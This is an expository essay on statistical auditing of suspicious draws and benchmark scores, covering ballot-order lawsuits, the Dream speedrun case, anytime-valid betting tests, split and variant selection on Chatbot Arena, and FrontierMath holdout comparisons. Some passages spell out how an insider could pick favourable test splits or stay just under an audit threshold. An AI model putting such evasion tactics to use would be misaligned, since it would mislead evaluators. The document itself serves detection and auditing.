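A count is most convincing when something other than the results determines where it starts and ends. The Republicans in 1984 used Caputo's entire time as clerk, and Byrne used Durkin's. Starting just after the last unfavourable result would be much less convincing, because it guarantees an unbroken streak.

An auditor who searches a long record for its most suspicious run has to correct for the search. The probability that 14 fair draws all produce a Democratic result is 1 in 16,384, but the probability of 14 Democratic results in a row somewhere in 41 fair draws is about 1 in 1,130. The count presented by Caputo's defence doesn't need this correction, because the defence was choosing draws that would weaken the case against him.

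The choice of end date also matters. If Byrne had included the Republican result of 2023, his record would have been 18 out of 19, with a probability of 20/2¹⁹, or about 1 in 26,000. But that draw took place hours after a lawsuit, and an insider who knows that people are watching may behave differently. An auditor should report the draws before and after a complaint separately, and not treat one unfavourable result afterwards as evidence that the earlier draws were honest.

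### How many others could have attracted suspicion

New Jersey has 21 county clerks, and a similar streak in any of their counties might have led to a lawsuit. A Bonferroni correction for all of them multiplies the probability by 21:

| Democrats first | One clerk | Any of 21 clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 41 draws | 1 in 52 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| 14 of 14 draws | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 780 |
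| 18 of 18 draws (2023) | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 12,500 |

All three records remain unlikely, but the choice of 21 is open to dispute. A reporter looking for a remarkable streak could search the whole country. If 3,000 honest officials each made 14 draws, the chance that at least one would get a result favouring their own party every time is about 17 per cent, so the defence's count would be unremarkable. Even with 3,000 officials, the odds of the full count would still be about 1 in 17 million.

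Other clerks besides Caputo and Durkin have attracted such remarks. Fox (2023), in *What's at stake in New Jersey's ballot draw*, joked that some county clerks have a magical ability to pick their party organisation's candidates first every time. An auditor who hears this should collect the records of all 21 clerks, not just multiply one clerk's odds by 21.

The correction matters more for short series. In Essex County's 2024 Democratic primary, candidates backed by the party organisation drew first place in all four contested races on one ballot. Gothamist puts the probability at 4.2 per cent. If all 21 counties had held equivalent draws, the chance of at least one such result would have been about 59 per cent. An observer from an election reform group attended the Essex draw and saw nothing improper.

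### When the counting stopped

People who watch a series of draws tend to complain when the record looks worst. If they recalculate an ordinary p-value after every draw, they get many chances to find a low one. In about 10 per cent of fair series of 20 draws, the p-value for too many Democratic results will fall to 0.05 or below at some point. If the series continues for long enough, this is certain to happen.

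The auditor can correct for this by assuming the worst case. Suppose the Republicans had checked the odds after every draw and were ready to sue once the odds reached 1 in 52 billion. They could have sued after 36 Democratic results in a row (1 in 69 billion), or after 40 in 41 with the exception among the first 36. The probability of one or the other is (32 + 36)/2⁴¹, or 1 in 32 billion. Multiplying by 21 to allow for the other clerks gives 1 in 1.5 billion.

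The defence's 14 out of 14 needs no correction for the choice of when to stop, because no shorter series of draws could have given equally strong evidence.

### The Dream case

A single calculation from a dispute over a video game illustrates all of these corrections. In October 2020 Dream, a popular YouTuber, submitted a speedrun of *Minecraft*, an attempt to finish the game as quickly as possible. The volunteer moderators who check such runs rejected it because his luck was implausibly good.

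To finish Minecraft, a player needs ender pearls, which computer-controlled characters sometimes trade for gold, and blaze rods, which some monsters drop when killed. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team (2020) counted both in six consecutive livestreams by the player Dream. He received pearls in 42 of 262 trades, while the chance set in the game's files, 20 in 423, would give about 12. He received rods from 211 of 305 monsters, while an even chance would give about 153.

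The moderators then corrected the odds in his favour:

| Correction | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Counting stopped at the worst moment | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Someone chose the luckiest streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | not needed |
| Someone chose the luckiest player | 1 in 1.2 million | not needed |

The stopping correction assumed a dishonest investigator who recalculated the p-value after every trade and stopped when it was low enough. Another correction allowed for 66 choices of which streams to test, because Dream's 11 streams contain 66 possible sequences of one or more consecutive streams. The final correction allowed for 1,000 players who might have attracted the same attention. The last two corrections applied only to pearls, because people noticed the pearls first and then checked the rods in the same streams.

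The Minecraft Speedrunning Team combined the two results with Fisher's method. Multiplying p-values exaggerates the evidence, because the product of two p-values from fair draws falls below 0.01 about 5.6 per cent of the time. If x is the product, the correct combined p-value is x(1 − ln x), which here is about 1 in 680 trillion. The moderators then allowed for ten kinds of random event that a cheat might alter. These form 90 ordered pairs, so they multiplied the p-value by 90 to get a final figure of 1 in 7.5 trillion.

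Some of these allowances are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. With a million players instead of 1,000, the final odds would still be about 1 in 9 billion. The moderators also looked for a fault in the game, but they found nothing in its code that could favour both items, and other leading players had much more ordinary luck.

Dream said he had hired an anonymous astrophysicist, who wrote a 19-page reply with far less extreme odds. In the comments under *Dream Investigation Results Official Report by the Minecraft Speedrunning Team* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, one reader put the reply's figure at 1 in 10 million and another put it closer to 1 in a million. A third quoted the reply as saying that cheating was not the only possible conclusion.

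Much of the argument was about whether stopping biased the count. A player stops trading in a run after getting enough pearls, so each successful run ends with a lucky trade. A commenter on the blog explained that this doesn't bias the total because the moderators had pooled all runs, including the failed ones. Someone who repeatedly flips a coin until it lands heads will still get about half heads over many rounds. Only the decision to stop altogether can bias the pooled count, and the moderators had already allowed for that. They rejected Dream's reply, insisting there was "no feasible, legitimate way" to get such luck, according to Smith in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*.

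In May 2021 Dream admitted that he had used a forbidden modification in about six streams. Vice's *Huge 'Minecraft' Streamer 'Dream' Embroiled in Bizarre Speedrunning Scandal* reports his explanation that a plugin made for his other videos had raised the rates. Vice also gives the moderators' odds as 1 in 177 billion, but that was their uncorrected figure for pearls alone. Dream insisted he had not cheated on purpose, and PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* reports that he had been "99% sure" the modification was not running. The moderators were right that somebody had altered the game, but long odds cannot show whether Dream knew. His folder of modifications might have helped settle that, but he said he had deleted it when the moderators asked to see it.

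### A running test that allows stopping at any time

An auditor who expects more draws can use a test that needs no correction for when the auditor stops. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets on each draw, multiplying the capital by 1.8 if the result favours the suspected insider and by 0.2 otherwise. When both results are equally likely, the average factor is (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, so the auditor can expect no profit from honest draws. After seven favoured results in a row the capital is 61, and after eight it is 110.

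Under the chance hypothesis, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the series continues, because nobody can profit on average from fair bets by choosing when to stop. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that this result holds for every stopping rule because the capital can never become negative. Suppose the auditor plans to stop at 100. If the capital reached 100 in more than 1 in 100 series, those series alone would bring the average final capital above 1, and no negative results could offset them.

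This limit is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states more simply that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most 50 per cent. The auditor can get a p-value by dividing 1 by the highest capital so far.

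In Essex County, 40 favoured results and one unfavourable one would have produced a capital of about 3.3 billion. This is weaker evidence than the exact odds of 1 in 52 billion, because the betting method lets the auditor stop at any time. But an auditor who had bet from the start would not have needed all 41 draws, since the capital would have passed 100 by the twelfth draw at the latest, wherever the single Republican result fell.

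An auditor who watches all 21 clerks at once should raise the threshold from 100 to 2,100. A clerk would then need 14 favoured results in a row to set off the alarm, because 13 would bring the capital to only 2,082.

The size of the bet determines which kinds of manipulation the test can detect:

| Factors for favoured and other results | Favoured results in a row needed to reach 100 | Share of favoured results above which capital tends to grow |
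|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 8 | 73 per cent |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 12 | 63 per cent |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 26 | 55 per cent |

With large bets, the auditor quickly catches an insider who wins nearly every draw, but loses money against one who wins 60 per cent. Small bets can catch the second insider, but with factors of 1.2 and 0.8 this would take about 230 draws at the average growth rate. The auditor can also divide the starting capital equally among all three bets and add up the results. The combined bet is still fair, and its total is always at least a third of what the best of the three would have produced with all the capital.

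The limit of 1 in 100 is slightly cautious because the capital usually jumps past 100. The true probability for the first bet is about 1 in 124. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an auditor can use a lower threshold by agreeing in advance to stop after a fixed number of draws. With a maximum of ten draws, for example, the auditor can raise the alarm at a capital of 61, after seven favoured results in a row. The chance of a false alarm is then 1 in 128.

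For evaluation splits, a favoured result could be a test set with fewer than 60 hard questions. An honest draw produces one about 47 per cent of the time, so the average factor is slightly below 1 and the limit of 1 in 100 still holds. The auditor loses some information by ignoring the size of each shortfall, but the rule is easy to explain and check.

The auditor has to fix the bet before seeing the results. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that an auditor who uses the p-value based on the highest capital may stop or continue, but may not change the later draws or the betting rule. If the auditor wants to vary the bet according to earlier results, the written rule must say how.

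An insider who knows the rule can evade it by accepting an unfavourable result whenever the capital nears 100. With factors of 1.8 and 0.2, the insider can win about 73 per cent of the draws indefinitely. The auditor can make this harder by giving the dated rule to an outsider and not telling the team which bet it contains.

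## Finding out whether a split or score was picked from many attempts

A betting rule needs a series of draws, but a developer may publish only one test set. The developer may have drawn hundreds in private and kept the one that suited its model best, or it may have tried many versions of the model on the same test set. In both cases the auditor has only one result to examine, and that result can look ordinary.

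### The arithmetic of a seed search

Suppose a model solves exactly half of a pool of 1,000 questions, and its developer reports the score on a test set of 200 drawn from that pool. If the developer draws the test set once at random, the expected score is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5/200 × 800/999). The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who tries 20 seeds and publishes the best split can expect a score of about 56 per cent.

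The p-value of that score will usually be unremarkable. P-values from honest draws are spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so g of them divide that range into g + 1 gaps of the same average length. The smallest p-value is therefore 1/(g + 1) on average, or about 0.048 for 20 seeds. A test at the 0.01 level flags the score only if at least one of the g draws has a p-value below 0.01, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^g.

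| Seeds tried | Expected score of the best split | Expected p-value | Chance of an alarm at the 0.01 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 0.5 | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 54 per cent | 0.17 | 5 per cent |
| 20 | 56 per cent | 0.048 | 18 per cent |
| 100 | 58 per cent | 0.01 | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | 60 per cent | 0.001 | over 99 per cent |

Trying only a few seeds brings most of the gain, and such short searches are also the hardest to detect. The true chance of catching the best of 20 seeds is a little lower, about 13 per cent, because the score moves in steps of half a point and the lowest score that passes the threshold, 58 per cent, has a p-value of 0.007. Testing at the 0.05 level would catch about 60 per cent of 20-seed searches but would raise more false alarms.

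An insider who knows the auditor's p-value threshold can choose a split that stays just above it. A score of 57.5 per cent has a p-value of 0.011, and finding a split with exactly that score takes about 260 draws on average. The search is quick because the model has to answer the 1,000 questions only once, after which the insider can look up its score on any split. The computing logs may then show a single evaluation run covering 1,000 questions, when the developer needed answers to only 200. An auditor who finds such a run should ask why the developer made it.

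The auditor can correct for selection by finding out how many splits the developer tried. Running the developer's script with other seeds doesn't reveal this, because the published seed's rank among them is only another estimate of the same p-value. If a folder contains 20 splits and the published one has the best score, the auditor replaces the p-value p with 1 − (1 − p)^20. A score of 56 per cent has a p-value of 0.035 as a single draw, but the best of 20 random draws will reach it about half the time, so selection is enough to explain the whole six-point surplus.

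### Different versions of Llama 4

The same arithmetic applies when a developer picks among versions of a model. The best-known dispute about this was on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard where people write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In early April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this ranking confused users who thought the model no better than lower-ranked ones. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

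The leaderboard's organisers published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model. They also added the downloadable version to the site, where it did much worse.

People also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, publicly denied this in April 2025. He attributed the uneven quality that users had noticed to outside services that had not yet set the model up properly. Yann LeCun's admission in 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks does not contradict that denial, because a company can choose among versions of a model without training any of them on test questions.

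The two practices also leave different evidence. If a developer enters one version for conversation and another for mathematics, each score may be correct for the version that produced it, but the table of results describes a model that nobody can use. An auditor can expose this by running the public model on the same tests. If a developer has trained on the test questions, the public model will reproduce the high scores, so the auditor needs new questions to detect the training. In the Llama 4 case, the organisers' statement and the ordinary version's poor result establish that Meta entered a special version, but they don't indicate whether Meta trained on test data.

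### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Three weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how often companies had tested models on Chatbot Arena before release. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The private models were in a set of about 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Outsiders could count these models because, even if a company kept a model's score secret, the model still had to answer the public's prompts.

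Meta's 27 private variants all appeared in March 2025, and the researchers found another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had ten in the same three months, and the start-up Reka had one. The researchers found none from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some providers knew they could test this way.

The study has two limitations as evidence against Meta. Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores, so they cannot show that Meta released the highest-scoring one. Several of them also worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models are on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models received few battles. They disclose both points.

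"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulates how much a provider could gain on Chatbot Arena by submitting many variants, whose average score is 1,200, and keeping the best. Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of battles. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so the two cannot describe the same simulation.

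In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers criticise this weakness. They argue that the simulation only draws numbers from a bell curve around 1,200 and that its result depends entirely on the width chosen for the curve. When they simulated 50 identical variants, the scores differed negligibly. Singh and colleagues, however, say their simulation generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them.

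Much of this disagreement comes from what each side assumed about the variants. Identical variants get different scores only by chance, and those differences shrink as votes accumulate, whereas score differences that reflect quality remain however many people vote. Singh and colleagues point out that companies at the end of a model's development often have several candidates that are good at different things. The organisers' assumption of identical variants is therefore less realistic, though it does isolate the part of the gain that is due to luck alone.

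Singh and colleagues also tested both cases on the live site. They submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point difference is consistent with noise. This supports their point, because a provider who may withdraw the lower score can benefit from that noise. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points from luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Two pairs are too few to estimate what a typical company would gain.

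### Unequal sampling

The leaderboard also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of all battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3 per cent. The organisers had also cut 205 of the 243 public models to almost no battles without telling their providers, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

The organisers had proposed a method that deliberately gives more battles to models whose scores are still uncertain, so unequal rates do not prove favouritism. An auditor who tested the pairings against equal chances would be using the wrong chance hypothesis. Singh and colleagues compared the rates with the proposed method and found that the rates often did not fit it.

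More battles also give a provider more of the public's prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the leaderboard's prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Unlike a gain from luck, such a gain would remain if more votes were collected from the same public, because it comes from adapting the model to the test.

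### The organisers' reply and later rules

The organisers first answered that they publish a score only for the model a provider releases, which prevents providers from reporting their highest test result. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the main complaint. A company can still submit dozens of models, release the one that scored highest and withdraw the rest without anyone seeing their scores.

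In a longer reply, Arena promised to state that every provider may test several variants. It also promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. It argued that the bias from selection vanishes quickly as new votes come in.

That is right for luck, provided the final score excludes the old votes. If it includes them, the remaining bias is proportional to their share of the total, so combining 2,000 lucky votes with 2,000 fresh ones leaves half the bias in place. An auditor would therefore use only the fresh votes. Against evenly matched opponents, 2,000 votes measure a score to within about 15 points, which is enough to detect a lucky gain of 50 points but not one of 10.

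Later rules mostly concern whether the tested model is the released one. Since September 2025 the organisers have kept a public log of changes to their method (LMArena, 2025). Under the policy of 30 April 2026, a provider must confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). If the two turn out to differ, the organisers remove the model until they can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that providers must keep a model available for testing for at least 30 days.

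These rules would have covered the special version of Llama 4 Maverick. But a written confirmation does not address selection, because a provider who tries 27 variants and releases the best can sign it truthfully. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently.

### Scoring the same model on a fresh draw

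The strongest check on a suspicious score is to test the same model on questions that someone else has drawn. In the seed search example, the model scored 56 per cent on the best of 20 splits. On fresh draws of 200 questions from the whole pool, it will average 50 per cent, however many seeds the developer tried. If the auditor leaves out the 200 published questions, the average falls to 48.5 per cent, because the published test set contains 112 of the 500 questions that the model can solve.

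An auditor doesn't need to guess what the insider selected for, or how, because the fresh draw gives an unbiased score whether the insider favoured easy questions, short ones or the ones this model happens to get right. But a single fresh draw cannot show that anyone searched through many draws, because an honest developer who got a lucky 56 per cent on their only draw would see the same fall in score.

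An auditor who can check several published scores can tell luck from selection. Scores from honest draws rise on a fresh draw about as often as they fall. Suppose a developer has published ten scores, each the best of 20 splits from a separate pool, and the auditor scores the model on all ten pools in full. The published scores will exceed the full-pool scores by about six points on average. With ten honest draws, the average gap would have a standard deviation of only one point.

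Other causes of a high score behave differently, and the auditor can tell many of them apart by running the public model on three sets of questions:

| What raised the published score | Original test set | Fresh draw from the pool | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private version of the model, or more computing time | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| A favourable seed | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
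| Training on the published test set | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Training on the whole pool | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Removing hard questions from the pool | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

The table assumes that the new questions are as hard as the original pool was before anyone interfered with it. This is the most difficult condition to meet, because different writers, or the same writers a year later, may produce harder questions. Drawing new questions from the same pool avoids this problem.

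Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it only shows whether a model has memorised the wording. *MathConstruct* (2025) compares models on a set of mathematics problems and on GPT-4o's rewritten versions. OpenAI's o1-mini had a score difference of 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6, which is significant for a single model but not after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 models tested. If somebody had picked the problems to suit a model, rewording would not have revealed it, because the reworded set contains the same problems.

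### FrontierMath and its holdout

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how hard a fresh-draw check can be when the developer owns the questions. The public learned of OpenAI's funding of the benchmark on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. OpenAI ran the test itself and had the solutions to the problems it used. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a holdout still in development, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

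Epoch AI's announcement of the 50-problem holdout gives no rule for choosing the problems. Comparing scores on held-out and other problems works best if the held-out ones are chosen at random. If the 50 were the last to be finished, or had the most careful authors, they could be harder or easier than the rest, and a gap in scores would be hard to interpret. A random draw from the finished list, before OpenAI received any solutions, would have avoided this.

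OpenAI was also to receive the statements of the held-out problems, so the economist Paul Romer called the holdout an illusion in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that if Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay others to do the same, or even pay the original authors for their solutions. This is a real weakness, although Romer offers no evidence that OpenAI did either. He also wrongly predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently.

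### Two scores for o3

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April 2025. The released o3 solved about 10 per cent of the problems, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had announced in December.

Chance does not explain the gap of 15 percentage points, which is about four times its standard error. OpenAI's score of 25.2 per cent came from an earlier set of 180 problems, which means about 45 were solved. Epoch AI's score of 10 per cent came from 290 problems, which means about 29 were solved.

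Epoch AI listed three innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, given it more computing time, or benefited from using a different set of problems. The different problems cannot explain the whole difference between the scores. Assuming that nearly all of the 180 problems are among the 290, o3 would have scored only about 16 per cent on the smaller set even if that set had included every problem o3 solved for Epoch AI.

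Computing time is a more plausible explanation. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, who said when OpenAI announced the score that o3 had reached it in "aggressive test-time compute settings". In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer says that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of at most 10 per cent and one of at least 25 per cent. Epoch AI's figure is therefore close to the lower score that OpenAI had already published.

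Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of the problems in one run, 35 per cent at least once in two runs, and 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs. A developer who counts a problem as solved after any successful attempt can therefore raise a score by more than picking the best of 1,000 seeds would in the earlier example. A tenfold increase in the limit on answer length had also raised the single-run score from 25 to 29 per cent.

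Glazer had also read the reasoning that o3-mini produced in OpenAI's high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and started again. This is modest evidence for the computing explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers would need less reasoning to reach them, but it covers only o3-mini, not o3. OpenAI's complete run records for both models, with the number of attempts per problem, would be much better evidence.

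### Comparing the held-out problems with the rest

Epoch AI has since published several comparisons for newer OpenAI models. FrontierMath has a main set, Tiers 1 to 3, and a smaller, harder set called Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them, with the other 53 solutions held out. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 problems entirely, so Romer's objection doesn't apply to them.

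The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and those for GPT-5 Pro come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The p-values below are from Fisher's exact test. Each is the probability of an imbalance at least this unlikely if the solved problems were spread over the two groups by chance alone.

| Model and problems | Solved, solution available to OpenAI | Solved, solution held out | p-value |
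|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 of 237 (52 per cent) | 22 of 53 (42 per cent) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25 per cent) | 11 of 20 (55 per cent) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18 per cent) | 10 of 20 (50 per cent) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs | 3 of 28 (11 per cent) | 5 of 20 (25 per cent) | 0.25 |

Only the first row suggests that having the solutions helps, and only weakly. A 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 25 points, so the result is compatible with both no advantage and a very large one.

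In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. From the GPT-5.2 Pro result, Epoch AI concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting, which would have made the model better at the problems OpenAI knew than at similar ones. The three Tier 4 rows are closer to one confirmation than three, because they use the same 20 held-out problems and the models tend to solve the same ones. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved.

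The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier, so an OpenAI model could have an advantage on the other 28 and still score lower on them than on the held-out ones. An auditor can check this with models from companies that have no access to FrontierMath. If those models also score 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the difference reflects difficulty. If they score equally on both parts, a difference in difficulty is not hiding an advantage for OpenAI's models.

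### The correction of June 2026

All of these comparisons used problems that Epoch AI later found to be unreliable. In October 2025, it reported that it had originally estimated the error rate at 7 per cent and that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems. The 2026 review found errors in 42 per cent, and Epoch AI had to correct or remove 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4.

Faulty problems can distort a comparison in either direction. If a problem has no correct answer, every model fails it, and the part with more such problems gets a lower score. If the answer key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly fails, while one that has memorised the key passes. An auditor should repeat the comparison on the corrected problems, which requires the models' saved answers and both versions of the key.

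A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may have learned it from the solutions. The auditor can count such matches among the problems that OpenAI had solutions to and among the held-out ones, and then do the same for other companies' models, because a model and a problem's author can make the same natural mistake. By contrast, several models evidently worked from the statement of one public FrontierMath problem, which contained an error. They answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as printed but was not the answer its author had in mind.

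### What a small holdout can detect

A holdout of 50 problems is too small to detect most advantages worth having. Suppose a model solves about 25 per cent of the problems, and the auditor compares 50 held-out problems with 240 others. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/240)) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

For the test to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the 5 per cent level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 19 points. A model would show a gap that large if it solved 25 per cent of the known problems but only about 6 per cent of the held-out ones. The test would detect a true gap of six points only about one time in seven.

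| Held-out problems | Other problems | Score | Gap that the test reliably detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 38 per cent | 40 points |
| 50 | 240 | 25 per cent | 19 points |
| 100 | 190 | 25 per cent | 15 points |
| 145 | 145 | 25 per cent | 14 points |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 25 per cent | 5 points |

Holding out more of the same 290 problems has limited benefit because every problem added to the holdout reduces the other group. If the auditor decides in advance to look only for an advantage on the known problems, the detectable gap in the second row falls from 19 to 17 points. Running the model many times removes the randomness in its answers, but 50 problems are still a small sample of possible problems.

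An auditor can reduce the uncertainty further by using results from other companies' models to see which problems are hard. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 main problems at least once, and 140 of those had been solved by at least two separate groups of models or experiments. If other models' results account for half of the variation between problems, adjusting for difficulty lets the auditor detect a gap as small as about 13 points, instead of 19.

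Glazer has suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing all models on them at once, and then publishing them. After ten months, an auditor would have 300 problems that no developer had seen before the test. The auditor could then compare a model's results on these with its results on 240 older problems. This would reliably detect a gap of about 10 or 11 points if the new problems are as hard as the old ones and the auditor tests the same version of the model throughout.

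## Moving from an improbable result to a finding of manipulation

A fresh draw or a long series of splits can leave an auditor almost certain that luck did not produce a developer's result. This does not establish manipulation, because honest mistakes, such as the randomisation errors in PREDIMED, can also produce results that would be very unlikely by chance. A tiny p-value is a reason to reject the chance hypothesis, but it does not establish which other explanation is right or what anyone intended.

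### The prosecutor's fallacy

A p-value of 1 in 10,000 means that an honest draw would produce a result at least this extreme about once in 10,000 draws. People easily mistake this figure for the probability that the draw was honest. Treating the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent as the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

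*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a simpler case. Someone who grew up in Peru very probably speaks Spanish, but someone who speaks Spanish probably did not grow up in Peru. The report, which the Royal Statistical Society commissioned, is about medical staff suspected of killing patients, where confusing the two probabilities has serious consequences. When Sally Clark was tried in Britain, accused of killing her two babies, a medical witness put the probability of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million. The figure was wrong, but even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent.

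If 100,000 evaluators each make one honest draw, about ten will get a result with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. An auditor who takes those odds to mean that each of the ten is 99.99 per cent certain to be guilty will be wrong about all ten.

### Comparing three explanations

To avoid the fallacy, the auditor has to consider both how probable the result is under each explanation and the prior, which is how probable each explanation was before the result was known.

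Suppose the published test set contains 38 or 39 hard questions instead of the expected 60, which has a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. The auditor considers manipulation, a software fault (meaning any unintended error in the draw) and chance. For illustration, assume that insiders manipulate 1 split in 1,000 and that 1 in 50 contains a fault. Assume also that half of the manipulated splits and a tenth of the faulty ones would have a shortage this large. In a million splits, the numbers would be:

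| Explanation | Splits | Probability of such a shortage | Splits with such a shortage | Share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 19 per cent |
| Software fault | 20,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 77 per cent |
| Chance | 979,000 | 0.0001 | 98 | 4 per cent |

Chance is now unlikely, but a fault is four times as probable as manipulation. The calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence and divides by the total:

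0.001 × 0.5 / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.979 × 0.0001) = 0.19

A smaller p-value would hardly change this. With odds of 1 in 52 billion, as in Mochary v. Caputo, the probability of manipulation would rise only from 19 to 20 per cent, because the p-value affects only the chance row. Distinguishing manipulation from a fault depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under manipulation than under a fault. Here it is 0.5/0.1, or five. Faults were 20 times as common as manipulation to begin with, so they are still four times as probable.

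A very extreme result can be evidence against manipulation, because a careful insider would avoid producing one. If only one in 20 manipulated splits had such a large shortage, the probability of manipulation would fall to 2 per cent.

### What would change the figures

The auditor can update the figures with each new finding. The probabilities below are again assumptions, listed in the order manipulation, fault, chance.

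| Further finding | Probability of the finding | Manipulation | Fault | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| A review that catches nine faults in ten finds none | 1, 0.1, 1 | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| A folder contains 500 discarded splits | 0.3, 0.01, 0.01 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| Both of these | | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Apparently complete logs show only one draw | 0.2, 1, 1 | 5% | 91% | 4% |
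| The auditor runs the script with new seeds and again gets too few hard questions | 0.05, 0.8, 0.01 | 2% | 98% | under 1% |

The row that combines two findings assumes they are independent under each explanation. The folder of discarded splits and a log of the runs that created them would be largely the same evidence, so the auditor should not count both in full.

The table also shows that a search for evidence can clear a developer if it finds none. Green and colleagues make the same point about medical cases, where a careful search that finds no other evidence may strongly suggest coincidence or another innocent cause.

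The result depends heavily on the priors:

| Prior for manipulation | Prior for a fault | Manipulation | Fault | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 2% | 93% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 70% | 28% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 5% | 94% | 1% |
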